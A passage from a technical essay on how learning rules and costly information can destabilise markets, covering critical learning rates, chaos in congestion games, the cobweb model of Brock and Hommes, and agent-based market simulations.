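Close to the equilibrium, each round multiplies the gap between the current share and the equilibrium share by the slope of the learning rule:

slope = 1 + ηλ(1 − λ)G′(λ)

Here G′(λ) is the rate at which the net gain from paying changes as more agents pay, and it is negative. A slope between 0 and 1 means that the gap shrinks steadily. A slope between −1 and 0 means that the share jumps past the equilibrium each round but lands closer to it every time. Below −1 it lands further away, and the equilibrium is unstable. The critical learning rate is therefore

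η = 2 / [λ(1 − λ)|G′(λ)|]

In the example, G′ is −0.301 at equilibrium and λ(1 − λ) is 0.249, which gives a critical rate of 26.7. At half that rate, 13.3, the slope is zero and small gaps close almost completely in one round.

Less noise in supply lowers the switching rate at which agents' choices start to cycle. The cost of the signal determines how informative the price is at equilibrium, so the critical rate in the example can be written as 14.2/(1 − λ), where λ is the share of agents who pay for the signal. Halving the noise cuts that share to 23.4% and the critical rate to 18.5. As the noise vanishes, the critical rate falls to 14.2. When fewer agents pay, a given number of extra payers has a larger effect on how informative the price is.

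The critical rate falls and then rises as the signal becomes more expensive. It is 87 when the signal costs 0.05, 27 at 0.1, 16 at 0.2 and 28 at 0.3. The population is least prone to cycles when the signal is cheap, because nearly everyone buys it and the price is already so informative that a few more buyers make little difference. It is most prone to cycles at intermediate costs, where the number of buyers strongly affects how informative the price is.

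Some agents respond only to the latest payoffs instead of accumulating weights. Under the logit rule, such agents pay with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βG)), where β is the intensity of choice. The slope is then βλ(1 − λ)G′(λ), without the 1 that represents memory of earlier rounds, so it reaches −1 sooner. The critical β in the example is about 14.1. The resting point moves slightly, to 48.4%, because logit agents sometimes choose the worse option. These mistakes help stability when there is little noise, since they keep some agents paying. Halving the noise raises the critical β to 15.9 but lowers the critical η.

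### What is known about congestion games

In a congestion game, agents choose among shared resources, such as two roads between the same towns, and the payoff from each resource depends on how many agents use it. Paying for a signal has the same structure, because the price reveals more of the signal as more agents pay, which reduces the advantage of paying.

Multiplicative weights can fail to settle even with two agents and two roads. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) studies the case where both agents start with the same probability of choosing the first road and face costs of at most 1. With identical roads and η = 10, almost every starting probability led to a cycle in which both agents favour one road, then both favour the other. With unequal roads and η = 40, the rule was chaotic, in the sense that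 there are uncountably many starting points for which the paths from any two keep coming arbitrarily close and then separating, without end.

*The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) extended this to large populations. Each road's travel time rises in proportion to its traffic, so the game can be described by two numbers. The first, b, is the equilibrium share on the first road, and the second, a, combines the learning rate with how steeply travel times rise. The equilibrium stops being stable at a = 2/[b(1 − b)], which is the formula above for a gain that falls in a straight line. If the equilibrium is an even split, the population moves to a two-round cycle once a exceeds 8. Any other split leads to chaos when a is large enough.

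Even when road choices are chaotic, the average share on each road over time converges exactly to the equilibrium share. But the average cost stays above the equilibrium cost, because crowded days add more to it than quiet days take away. The excess is proportional to the variance of the share. When the equilibrium split is even and a is very large, nearly everyone takes the same road each day, and the average cost approaches twice the minimum.

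These results carry over to the Grossman-Stiglitz market to different degrees, because its gain from paying is a curve rather than a straight line.

*Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) proves that in the road game, an equilibrium that attracts nearby shares attracts every starting share strictly between 0 and 1. The same holds in the example, because a one-variable rule of this kind always settles if it has no two-round cycles, and these first appear at the critical rate of 26.7. Just above the critical rate, the cycles are small. At η = 31.5, the share alternates between 35% and 69%.

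The result about chaos also holds here. In *Family of Chaotic Maps from Game Theory*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2018) proved chaos for two agents using a test that doesn't depend on a straight line. If some share rises in the first round but is below its starting value after the third, the rule has a three-round cycle and is chaotic. A share of 25% passes this test in the example with η = 50, where it goes to 98%, then 63%, then 22%. The same argument works for any sufficiently high learning rate unless the gain from paying when nobody pays exactly equals the loss from paying when everybody does. But this kind of chaos involves only some starting shares, so a typical population might still settle into a regular cycle.

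The result about averages only partly carries over. The log-odds of paying stay within bounds, so the gains and losses added to them must average zero, and payers and free-riders do equally well over time. The average share of payers would therefore equal the equilibrium share if the gain from paying were linear in that share, but it is curved. In the cycle at η = 31.5, an average of 52% of agents pay, compared with 46.9% in equilibrium. The price is nevertheless slightly less informative on average (0.774 instead of 0.779), because it loses more informativeness in rounds with few payers than it gains in the others.

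The result about average cost does not carry over directly, since the equilibrium share in the 1980 market doesn't maximise welfare. Agents still lose by switching, because they tend to pay for information in the rounds when paying is a bad choice. In the same cycle, each does about 0.008 worse per round than an agent that always pays or one that never pays. This gives agents a reason to stick to one option, and each agent that does so makes the swings smaller.

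### Changing the learning rule

Gradual forgetting makes a population less stable by lowering the critical learning rate. Bielawski and colleagues studied agents that discount a fraction f of their accumulated log-odds each round before adding the latest result. With f = 0 this is multiplicative weights, and with f = 1 it is the logit rule. In the example, the critical rate falls from 26.7 with no forgetting to 20.6 when f is 0.5 and 14.1 when f is 1. Forgetting has this effect because it reduces the weight of past results, which otherwise limit sudden changes.

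Forgetting can make the instability simpler. In a road game with an equilibrium share of 40%, Bielawski and colleagues found chaos without forgetting. At f = 0.25, chaos began only at a much larger a, and at f = 0.5 the worst outcome was a two-round cycle. Agents with no memory can never be chaotic, in the road game or the 1980 market, because a higher share this round always means a lower one next round. The Grossman-Stiglitz example needs more forgetting than the road game because its gain when nobody pays is over three times its loss when everybody does. At very high learning rates, f has to exceed about 0.71 for a two-round cycle to replace chaos.

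Mixed learning rates help stabilize a population only to the extent that they lower its average rate. If all agents are equally likely to pay for information, the critical value of 26.7 applies to the mean of their learning rates. A population with half its agents at η = 50 and half at η = 1 has a mean of 25.5, so it is just stable, although a population made up only of the fast learners would be unstable.

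Differences in how inclined agents are to pay can raise the critical rate more, because agents that almost always or almost never pay hardly change their behaviour after one result. Suppose half the agents pay with a probability of 85% and the other half with a probability of 9%, which leaves the total share of agents paying nearly the same. The critical rate is then 62 instead of 26.7. The 2018 paper by Chotibut and colleagues shows that with only two agents, the outcomes in which they take different roads are stable at any learning rate. Each agent responds to what the other does, so once they are on different roads, neither has a reason to switch.

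A small change to the formula can also prevent cycles. Palaiopanos and colleagues compared the exponential rule with a linear one, which multiplies each option's weight by 1 − ε × cost, where ε is the learning rate. They proved that the linear rule converges in every congestion game with finitely many agents, even if the agents have different rates, as long as the weights stay positive. This condition limits how strongly an agent can react to one bad round. In the example, a payer loses at most 0.071 relative to a free-rider, which happens when everyone pays. Keeping the weights positive therefore requires an effective rate below 14.0, well under the 26.7 at which the equilibrium would become unstable. Palaiopanos and colleagues note that the two rules have the same standard performance guarantees and that the literature makes little distinction between them, so a designer might choose the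 one that can cycle without noticing.

Another common remedy is reducing the learning rate over time. If η is 50 divided by the square root of the number of rounds so far, it drops below 26.7 in the fourth round. But if payoffs were a hundred times as large, the same schedule would take about 35,000 rounds to reach the stable range. In the road game, Chotibut and colleagues showed that behavior can stay chaotic forever if the population grows as fast as the learning rate falls, because costs grow with the population. Steadily rising stakes would have the same effect on agents that pay for signals.

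Letting agents adjust their own learning rates may not help either. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn slowly when one option has clearly done better in the past and quickly when both have done about the same, on the reasoning that agents with little to lose should explore. Over a cycle the two options do about equally well on average, so this rule pushes the learning rate towards its maximum just when agents should slow down. The paper proves that chaos persists in large populations when the rate always stays above some positive minimum.

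Fear of rare, large losses has a mixed effect. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) adds such a loss to one of the two roads. Agents share a risk estimate that rises after many of them have used that road, which discourages crowding, but with a delay. In the paper's main example, the equilibrium would lose stability at a = 9.5 without the risk. With the risk and a quickly adapting estimate, it still attracts nearby shares at a = 15.5. This is partly because fear reduces use of the risky road to about 20%, and a more lopsided split is harder to destabilise.

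However, the equilibrium at a = 15.5 coexists with two chaotic patterns, and the starting point determines where the population ends up. A small shock would die out, but a large one could set off lasting swings. In the plain road game, by contrast, a stable equilibrium attracts every mixed population. The model assumes linear costs, so its thresholds don't apply directly to paying for signals. But agents who pay take larger positions than free-riders, so they too could plausibly fear rare losses.

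### Are real learning rates too small for this to matter?

The critical learning rate of 26.7 depends on the units of payoff, so we can't tell from the number alone whether it is realistic. If every payoff in the example were a hundred times as large, the critical rate would be 0.267. β depends on the units too. A better measure is how much one result changes an agent's odds of paying for a signal again. At the critical rate, an agent that pays 0.1 for a signal and gains nothing from it cuts those odds by a factor of 14. In the limit of little noise, the factor is 4. Most sensible learners would react less strongly than that to a single round.

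Bielawski and colleagues point out that experiments with people often find large intensities of choice, sometimes in double digits. This is some evidence against assuming that learning is always gentle. But those estimates also depend on the size of the payoffs in each experiment, so they cannot be compared directly with the 14 in this example.

Population size matters less here than in the 2019 road model. There, doubling the number of drivers doubles the travel time on each road at any given split, so any fixed learning rate becomes too high once there are enough drivers. Here, the gain from paying for a signal depends on the share of agents who pay and does not grow with the population. Adding agents can reduce the noise per agent if the random part of total supply stays the same. Doubling the population then has the same effect as halving σ_x, which lowers the critical rate from 26.7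 to 18.5, but the critical rate stays above 14.2 however large the population becomes.

Delayed feedback is a much stronger reason to worry about modest learning rates. So far, agents have learned what paying earned before making their next choice. A trader may have to wait much longer to find out whether a signal was worth buying, and in the meantime everyone keeps reacting to an old shortage or surplus of payers. If results arrive D rounds late, the critical rate in the example is

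η = 26.7 × sin(π/(4D + 2))

This is a standard result for delayed corrections, applied to small deviations from equilibrium.

| Delay in rounds | Critical learning rate | Length of the cycle in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.7 | 2 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 6 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 42 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 402 |

With a ten-round delay, agents lose stability even if a wasted payment of 0.1 lowers their odds of paying again by only 18%. With a hundred-round delay, a 2% reduction is enough. In such a population, the share would change far less from one round to the next than it does at η = 40. It would drift up for a couple of hundred rounds and then back down.

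Luck can also cause large swings in the share of agents who pay, even when the learning rate is far below the critical one. The calculations above assume that agents learn the expected gain from paying, but real agents see actual profits. In the example, the difference between a payer's profit and a free-rider's has a standard deviation of about 0.57 in a single round. All payers see the same signal, so they share the same luck. If every agent used that difference directly to update its weights at η = 1, a typical deviation from its expected value would move the paying share by about 14 percentage points.

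Lower learning rates reduce both problems but make agents slower to adjust. At η = 0.1 with no delay, a small gap takes about 92 rounds to halve, and the cost of the signal or the amount of noise may have changed by then. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations of 20 devices choosing among three wireless networks, in which multiplicative weights and a variant of it failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy rules. The researchers who ran them blamed the variant's poor performance on slow stabilisation.

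## What if the agents who do not pay push prices away from value?

In the Grossman-Stiglitz market, agents who don't pay for information still learn some of it from the price and trade on what they learn. In other markets, agents who don't pay may instead follow a free rule of thumb, which can push the price away from the level at which the market would settle. *A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) studies a market of this kind and finds that charging for a good forecast can cause instability that would not occur if the forecast were free.

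Producers in this market sell a crop that takes one round to grow, so they must decide how much to plant before they know the price. Each round, a producer can either pay c for a perfect forecast of the next price or use a free "naive" forecast, which assumes the last price will repeat. Producers then compare what the two forecasts earned in the latest round and choose again by the logit rule, with intensity of choice β.

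A naive producer learns nothing from the producers who pay. A perfect forecast requires knowing how much everyone else is about to supply, which a producer can't tell from last round's price. Acting on naive forecasts also tends to make them wrong. After a high price, naive producers plant more, and the extra supply drives the price down. They then plant too little, and the price goes back up. Economists call this the cobweb model and have long used it to explain cycles in hog and corn prices.

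### How the cost drives out the stabilising agents

Suppose that when the price rises by one unit, demand falls by d units, and that when producers expect a price one unit higher, they supply s more units. Let r be the ratio s/d. Let x(t) be the gap between the price in round t and the steady-state price, at which supply equals demand when everyone forecasts correctly. If a share λ of producers pay, supply equals demand when

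−x(t+1) = r[λx(t+1) + (1 − λ)x(t)]

which gives

x(t+1) = −r(1 − λ)x(t) / (1 + rλ)

If every producer pays, the price returns to the steady state in one round. If none pay, each gap between the price and the steady state is r times as large as the last and in the opposite direction, so the gaps grow when r is above 1. For the gaps to shrink at such values of r, the share of producers who pay, λ, must be greater than (r − 1)/(2r). For r = 1.5, more than one producer in six has to pay.

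Whether producers want to pay depends on how much the price moves. When production costs rise with the square of output, as Brock and Hommes assumed, a forecast error of e lowers profit by (s/2)e². A naive producer's error is simply the change in price since the last round, so the net gain from paying is

G = (s/2)[x(t) − x(t−1)]² − c

At the steady state the price doesn't change, both forecasts are right, and G = −c whatever share of producers pay. G is also −c in the Grossman-Stiglitz market without noise, as soon as anyone pays. Under the logit rule, the cost then sets the share of payers:

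λ = 1 / (1 + e^(βc))

These remaining payers are making a mistake, since the free forecast is just as good. But when r is above 1, the market is stable only if enough of them keep making it. A higher β means fewer mistakes, and the steady state becomes unstable at

β = (1/c) ln[(r + 1)/(r − 1)]

For r = 1.5 and c = 1, this is ln 5, or about 1.61. For r = 2.7 and c = 1, the formula gives 0.78, and *Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Hommes, 2005) reports an example with the same values in which stability ends at about 0.77.

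If the perfect forecast is free, half the producers use it at the steady state. Each gap is then r/(2 + r) times the last one, which is always less than 1, so the steady state is stable at any β. Brock and Hommes proved that the price then returns to the steady state from any starting point. The cost also does not destabilize the market when r is below 1, because the market would settle even if every producer were naive.

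The critical β therefore only falls as information becomes more expensive, and doubling the cost halves it. In the Grossman-Stiglitz example, by contrast, the critical learning rate fell and then rose as the cost increased.

### One cycle, round by round

The table shows the market over ten rounds, using values for which Hommes found chaotic prices: s = 1.35, d = 0.5, c = 1 and β = 5. The price starts slightly above the steady state.

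| Round | Gap from steady-state price | Net gain from paying | Share paying for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | – | 0.7% |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.98 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.35 | −0.85 | 1.4% |
| 3 | −0.89 | 0.03 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 75% |
| 5 | −0.10 | −0.79 | 1.9% |
| 6 | 0.25 | −0.92 | 1.0% |
| 7 | −0.66 | −0.44 | 10% |
| 8 | 1.26 | 1.48 | 99.9% |
| 9 | −0.0006 | 0.07 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.0002 | −1.00 | 0.7% |

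At first the price barely moves, so a perfect forecast isn't worth its cost and almost all producers forecast naively. Their planting more than doubles the gap between price and value each round. By round 3 the price swings are large enough for the perfect forecast to cover its cost, and over the next two rounds enough producers buy it that the gap shrinks. Once it has shrunk, they stop paying, and the swings grow again.

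The second swing is larger. In round 8, naive producers expect a price 0.66 below the steady state and get one 1.26 above it. That error costs them 2.48, well over what the forecast costs. Nearly everyone buys the forecast for the next round, which brings the price almost exactly back to the steady state. The 59% who buy it for the round after that gain nothing from it. The price then looks stable for several rounds, but its distance from the steady state grows by a factor of about 2.6 each round, and after about nine rounds the forecast is worth buying again.

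The cost also determines how large the price swings must become before producers pay. Paying breaks even when the price changes by √(2c/s) in one round, so quadrupling the cost doubles this threshold.

### From a two-round cycle to chaos

Just above the critical β, the price settles into a regular cycle between a high and a low value. It changes by the same amount every round, so the gain from paying stays constant, and the share of producers who pay stays at (r − 1)/(2r). With r = 1.5, one producer in six pays every round. The population is therefore stable if stability means a settled paying share, even though the price keeps alternating. The cycles in the last section arose because the paying share itself overshot.

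With c = 1, this pattern lasts until β reaches about 4.6. Beyond that, the share of payers fluctuates too, and the price can become chaotic. Brock and Hommes proved that if r is above 1 and the perfect forecast costs anything, the market has a strange attractor for a set of β values with positive measure. A strange attractor is an intricate set of states through which the market moves without repeating. Positive measure means that a β drawn at random from a suitable range has some chance of producing one. They did not prove that every high β leads to chaos. In simulations of his example, Hommes found that almost every starting point led to the same strange attractor.

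The proof uses paths that move away from the steady state and later return to it, known as homoclinic orbits. Such a path is a standard sign of chaos. Rounds 8 to 10 in the table show why the market comes close to having one when β is high. Naive producers drive the price away from the steady state, then nearly all producers switch to paying, which brings the price almost exactly back.

If β is infinite, everyone always picks the forecast that did better last time, and the chaos disappears. The swings grow until all producers pay at once. The price then lands exactly on the steady state, where everyone can safely use the naive forecast. But Hommes points out that with small random shocks to demand, the price lands only near the steady state, and the swings start again.

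### Which changes make the market stable again?

A better free forecast can stabilise the market without anyone paying. *Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations* (Branch, 2002) adds an adaptive forecast, an average of all past prices that gives the most weight to recent ones. Each round, the new average is γ times the old average plus (1 − γ) times the latest price. If this forecast is free, the steady state is stable even at very high β, as long as r is below 2 and γ is above r − 1. For r = 1.5, this means the latest price must get less than half the weight.

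The limit is 2 because the two free forecasts do equally well at the steady state, so half the producers still use the naive one. Having that option makes the market harder to stabilise. If every producer used the adaptive forecast, a γ above 0.2 would be enough to stabilise the market at r = 1.5.

Branch's result also depends on the adaptive forecast being free. If it costs anything at all, producers abandon it for the naive forecast in calm periods, and instability returns once β is high enough. Even so, a cheap adaptive forecast lets the market stay stable at a higher β than it could without one.

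Rules that look further back work similarly. *Adaptive rational equilibrium with forward looking agents* (Brock, Dindo and Hommes, 2006) simulated a market with r = 5 and added free rules one at a time. The first added rule predicted that the price from two rounds ago would return, the next the price from three rounds ago, and so on. The swings shrank with each addition, and the price settled once there were five free rules, including the naive one. In general, when β is very high, the steady state is stable if the number of such rules is at least r. Producers then split evenly among the rules, so their combined forecast is an average of past prices.

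Slower switching doesn't help if producers follow replicator dynamics. In the Grossman-Stiglitz market, that rule brought every mixed population to equilibrium. But *Replicator dynamics in a Cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations* (Branch and McGough, 2006) finds that the same rule makes the cobweb market's steady state unstable whenever r is above 1, however slowly producers switch. Payers lose c every round at the steady state, so their share shrinks towards zero, whereas under the logit rule some producers keep paying by mistake.

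However, Branch and McGough proved that the share of agents who pay recovers whenever it gets too low, because the growing price swings make paying profitable again. With r = 2 and c = 1, their simulations produced an 18-round cycle at one switching speed, a 36-round cycle at a slightly higher one, and what looks like chaos at even higher speeds, though they did not prove that it was chaos.

When producers can foresee what other producers will choose, the market can still become unstable, but not chaotic. In the main model of Brock, Dindo and Hommes, producers choose between forecasts by what each will earn in the next round, which depends on everyone else's choice. Paying still brings no benefit at the steady state, so the critical β is the same as before. Above it, the market always ends up in the two-round cycle, no matter how high β is. Producers anticipate large errors, and enough of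 them pay to stop the swings from growing. In the limit of very high β, the widest possible price range is 1/r of what it was in the original model, or two-thirds for r = 1.5.

This version needs an awkward assumption, because a producer who knew exactly what each forecast would earn could work out the next price and would have no reason to buy the forecast. Brock and colleagues imagined an expert manager who offers to run the business for a guaranteed profit but keeps the fee secret. They regarded this as a theoretical benchmark, not a realistic market. When they let naive producers estimate their own profits by assuming that the price would not change, chaotic swings returned at high β, though they were smaller than in the original model. Brock and colleagues also suspected that foresight could make asset markets less stable, because a high forecast there raises the price instead of lowering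 it.

The instability also arises with a single producer, rather than many who choose differently. Brock and colleagues considered a representative producer with the same foresight who can choose any probability of receiving the perfect forecast. The cost rises at least in proportion to that probability. When r is above 1, this producer also ends up in a two-round cycle. The benefit of a better forecast vanishes as the price settles, so the producer stops buying before the market is stable.

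### When is the cost to blame?

In the cobweb market, the cost of information causes instability only if the free forecasts would be destabilising by themselves. More generally, Brock and Hommes proved that when agents can choose among forecasts that all differ in cost, the steady state is unstable at high enough β if it would be unstable with everyone using the cheapest forecast.

*Eductive stability may not imply evolutionary stability* (Naimzada and Pireddu, 2020) gives what looks like a counterexample. In its cobweb market r is 0.95, so the price would settle even if producers used naive forecasts. Producers instead choose among an optimistic forecast, which is always too high by a fixed amount, a pessimistic one, which is too low by the same amount, and an unbiased one, which may cost more. If all three cost the same, the steady state is stable whatever the size of the bias. When the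 unbiased forecast costs 0.1 more and β is 10, the steady state is unstable for biases between about 0.39 and 0.85. Producers then alternate between optimism and pessimism, and the price swings with them. Larger biases make the steady state stable again, because the biased forecasts become so poor that the unbiased one is worth buying even when the price is steady.

This example fits the rule if switching between the cheap forecasts counts as part of free forecasting. The stability condition implies that, without the unbiased forecast, any bias above about 0.33 would make the market unstable. The extra cost drives producers away from the one forecast that would keep the price steady. So it is not enough to test whether the market is stable under one free rule, since agents may switch among several.

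Learning from the price can also be destabilising, depending on the market. In Goldbaum's market, it was destabilising when few traders did research. But if dividends there tended to return to a fixed average, free-riders could learn to read the price as long as some traders did research.

Agents in a market like Grossman and Stiglitz's 1980 model may also use cheap rules to decide whether information is worth buying. *Information Dynamics in Financial Markets* (de Fontnouvelle, 2000) models traders who must forecast the future value of information and often use simple forecasts because better ones cost more. Brock and colleagues cite this model as an example of the cobweb mechanism producing complicated price swings in a financial market. Noise in the price may therefore not be enough to keep such a market stable if traders use a poor rule to judge the value of information.

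Language models do not always forecast naively. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that when every trader in an asset market ran on the same frontier model, the traders acted as fundamentalists, who expect the price to return to the asset's value. The market then behaved much as it would if everyone forecast rationally. But some advanced models dropped this strategy when it stopped working, so a market that is stable under the models' initial strategy may later become unstable.

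## Do simulated markets become steadier when agents can buy information?

Simulated markets often become less steady when agents can start and stop paying for information, though they can be calmer while many agents are paying. The answer also depends on the comparison, because researchers have compared these markets with ones where the same agents could not buy information, where it cost less, and where everyone already had it.

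### More switching agents, more volatility

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2013) made the most direct comparison in *Impact of information cost and switching of trading strategies*. They simulated a continuous double auction, where traders post offers to buy or sell and a trade takes place whenever two offers match. The asset's value starts at 20 and then moves at random. In every run, 12% of traders always know the current value, and 58% trade on forecasts with random weights. The other 30% know only the value from 1,200 rounds ago. They forecast the price from that old value, the average price since then and the midpoint of the best current offers, using a genetic algorithm to improve the weight they give each one.

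Some or all of this last group can be switching agents, who may pay in any round to learn the current value. Liu and colleagues set the switching agents' share of the whole market at 0%, 7%, 15%, 22% or 30%. They ran each setting 30 times, using the same 30 sequences of random events for every setting. Average volatility rose with each increase in the share, from 0.00043 without switching agents to 0.00054, 0.00069, 0.00079 and 0.00090.

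The extra volatility did not come from prices following value more closely. In a test run, the value's returns had a standard deviation of about 0.0005 per round. If the volatility figures are also standard deviations, a price that tracked value perfectly would have the same volatility. The price's volatility was 0.00090, so most of its movement must have come from something else.

Within the market where 30% of traders could switch, however, volatility was high when fewer than 20% of those traders paid for information and low when more than 70% did.

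Both findings can be true because one compares different markets and the other compares different moments in the same market. Suppose volatility is 0.0005 during the third of the time when most switching agents pay for information, and 0.0011 the rest of the time, when few do. Average volatility is then 0.0009, about twice the level in a market without switching agents, even though the market is calmer when more agents pay.

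### Is poor forecasting to blame?

Liu and colleagues attribute the higher volatility to inaccurate forecasts. Switching agents earned less as their number grew, and they infer from this that the agents' forecasts were getting worse. But returns can also fall because more informed traders compete to profit from the same mistakes. Switching agents also forecast the same way as the uninformed traders they replaced unless they buy information, in which case they know the value exactly. If accuracy were all that mattered, adding switching agents should have made the market calmer.

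Switching is a more likely cause. Each round, a switching agent checks how well its free forecast and the true value would have predicted the last price. It pays for information if the free forecast's error was at least as large as the true value's error plus the cost, which averaged 0.36. An agent that starts paying therefore tends to change its forecast a lot. If 30% of the market moved its forecast by 0.36 in the same round, the average forecast would move by about 0.11, or 0.5% of a price of 20. That is about eleven times the typical change in value over one round. The agents have different weights, so they probably won't all switch together, but even a fraction of that movement would be noticeable.

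A shortcut in the rule can also cause unnecessary switching. An agent that didn't pay last round doesn't know what the value was, so it uses the last price instead. This makes it look as if the true value would have predicted the price perfectly. Suppose the free forecast keeps missing the price by 0.40, while the true value is 0.10 away from it. An agent that isn't paying compares 0.40 with the cost of 0.36 and decides to pay. Once it has paid, it compares 0.40 with 0.46, the cost plus the 0.10 error, and stops. The agent therefore switches every round even though nothing else has changed. This is a different problem from the overshooting that fast learning causes. Liu and colleagues did not run the market without this shortcut, so it is unclear how much of the extra volatility comes from it.

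They also fixed the cost in advance, by running the market 200 times without switching agents and setting the cost equal to the difference in profit between informed and uninformed traders. On average, the signal therefore costs what it is worth when only the original 12% know the value. Switching agents can still gain by buying only when their free forecasts are poor, and they earned more than uninformed traders after paying the cost. But the cost stays the same if the signal becomes less valuable as more traders buy it. The agents would not respond directly to that drop in value, because they compare forecast errors, not profits.

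This rule may even reverse the negative feedback that stabilizes the Grossman-Stiglitz equilibrium. When many agents pay for information, their trading pulls the price towards value and away from the free forecasts. The errors in those forecasts then grow, so paying looks better. The price stays closer to the free forecasts when few agents pay, which makes those forecasts look accurate.

The correlation between buying information and low volatility doesn't show that buying information steadies the market. Agents pay when prices have been far from their free forecasts, which is more likely after the value has moved a long way from its level 1,200 rounds earlier. Rounds with many payers may therefore differ in other ways that affect volatility. Some direct effect is still plausible, because traders who know the value all make offers close to it. Runs in which a fixed group of agents always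 paid would show how much of the steadiness comes from the information. Comparing them with the original runs would show how much volatility agents add by switching between paying and not paying.

### What happens as information gets more expensive?

In *An Evolutionary Model of Financial Market Efficiency with Costly Information*, Pastushkov (2024) varied the cost of information instead of the number of agents who could buy it. In each round, his 100 traders decide whether to buy a perfect signal of what an asset will pay next. Those who don't buy it extrapolate from past payoffs and learn nothing from the price. Traders invest everything they can when the price looks low enough, so those who do well gain more influence over the price.

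They make this decision with an upper confidence bound algorithm, a standard method for bandit problems, in which an agent can learn how good its options are only by trying them. Each trader picks the option with the higher score:

average past return + 0.001 × √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the trader has tried that option. The second term encourages traders to try neglected options.

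Pastushkov ran the market 50 times at each of ten signal costs and measured mispricing, the average percentage gap between the price and the discounted payoff. When the signal cost between 0.02 and 0.08 a round, informed traders came to control most of the wealth and mispricing was low. At a cost of 2, they took about 1,500 rounds to overtake the uninformed traders, and mispricing was high until then. At a cost of 4 or more, informed traders soon disappeared, and mispricing settled at about 0.8%.

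A price that contained no information about the next payoff would produce the same 0.8%, because payoffs change randomly each round with a standard deviation of 1%, and the average size of such a change is 0.8%. The market at high costs was therefore stable only in the sense that the share of agents paying for information had settled at zero.

A rough calculation suggests why traders stop paying for the signal somewhere between a cost of 2 and a cost of 4. When uninformed traders set the price, an informed trader gains by staying out of the asset before a bad payoff, which is worth about 0.4% of the money invested per round. At the start, the asset's total supply is worth about 60% of all traders' wealth. A trader with the average wealth of 500 can therefore invest about 300 and gains 1.2 from the signal, while one with the maximum of 1,000 gains 2.4. At a cost of 2, the signal is worth buying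 only for the richest traders, and at a cost of 4 it isn't worth buying for anyone. In the Grossman-Stiglitz model, wealth doesn't affect the signal's value to a trader in this way, because it doesn't affect how much of the asset the trader buys.

Mispricing was higher when the signal was free than when it cost 0.02, at least early on, and uninformed traders at first held more of the wealth. Pastushkov (2024), in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents*, traces this to synchronised learning. When the signal is free, all informed traders earn the same percentage return and revise their estimates in the same way. They are then more likely to try the uninformed option in the same round, which leaves nobody to correct the price. A fixed cost takes a larger percentage from poor traders than from rich ones, so their estimates differ and they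 experiment at different times. A small cost steadied this market by making the agents less alike, which is not how a cost works in the Grossman-Stiglitz model.

The later paper also lets traders choose how much of their wealth to invest: 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Combined with the choice of whether to pay for the signal, this gives them ten strategies. At costs of up to 0.08, most traders tended to pay, but prices were less accurate than in the earlier model because some traders held back money, which kept the price below value. At costs of 2 or more, prices were mostly more accurate than in the earlier model. Informed traders kept a sizeable share of the wealth even at costs that had eliminated them in that model. Traders who usually paid had learned to invest very little when they tried going without the signal, so they lost less money when they experimented.

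Fewer traders settled on one strategy when information was cheap, even though prices were then more accurate. After 8,000 rounds, Pastushkov checked how many traders used a single strategy at least 80% of the time over the next 2,000. Between 68% and 82% did so when information cost 2 or more, compared with about half when it cost 0.02 to 0.08. Only about a third of the settled traders at these lower costs were using the strategy that would have earned them most, compared with about 60% at the higher costs. Pastushkov sees this as a form of unspoken collusion, though slow learning among ten strategies could also explain some of it.

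### Wrong in the short run, close to value in the long run

Accurate prices can attract trend followers, who then make prices less accurate. In the market simulated in *On information efficiency and financial stability* (2010), uninformed traders who follow price trends trade little until informed traders have brought prices close to value. The trend followers' share of trading then grows, as long as information costs anything.

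Diks and Dindo (2008), in *Informational differences and learning in an asset market with boundedly rational agents*, studied what happens next when uninformed agents do try to read the price. In their market, an agent can pay to learn an asset's next dividend. The others infer it by multiplying the price by their estimate of the dividend yield, which is the next dividend divided by the current price. After each round they update this estimate:

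new estimate = α × old estimate + (1 − α) × latest yield

If the share of agents who pay for information, λ, is fixed, the price converges to value when λ is greater than (1 − α)/2. With α = 0.99, that threshold is 0.5% of agents. Below it, errors grow because misjudging the yield moves the actual yield much further in the opposite direction, as in Goldbaum and Panchenko's market.

Diks and Dindo then let agents switch under a round-by-round version of replicator dynamics. As the price becomes more accurate, agents stop buying information. If information costs anything and agents never choose at random, the market has no steady state. If some agents choose at random each round, there is a steady state where the price fully reveals the dividend, because a few agents always buy information by chance. This steady state is stable only if enough agents choose at random, which in the main example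 means at least 0.1% each round. This resembles the cobweb market, where stability also depended on agents who kept buying information by mistake.

With less experimentation, the market goes through cycles. The share of agents who pay drops below the threshold, and the price keeps moving away from value. Eventually uninformed agents do so badly that paying becomes the better choice. In the example, this happens when they misjudge the yield by about 30%. The share who pay then jumps, the price returns to value, and agents again begin to stop paying. Diks and Dindo call this a "dynamic equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

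In the full model, agents must also learn how fast dividends grow. Even if everyone is informed about the next dividend, the price overreacts to news, because one good dividend raises everybody's estimate of future growth. Uninformed agents make this overreaction larger but shorter. In the main simulation, the average values imply that the initial overreaction is about 3.6 times as large as in a market where everyone is informed, but half of it disappears within about 19 quarters instead of 69. Overall, the typical gap between price and value is nearly twice as large, and although prices constantly deviate from value, they don't drift away from it permanently.

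News also keeps more agents paying for information. In the steady state without news, about 9% of agents pay, while the average values in the simulation with news correspond to about 28%. This is probably because each piece of news leads uninformed agents to misread the price again, which makes information worth buying. News thus has some of the same effect as random supply in the Grossman-Stiglitz model.

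### When learning and switching disturb each other

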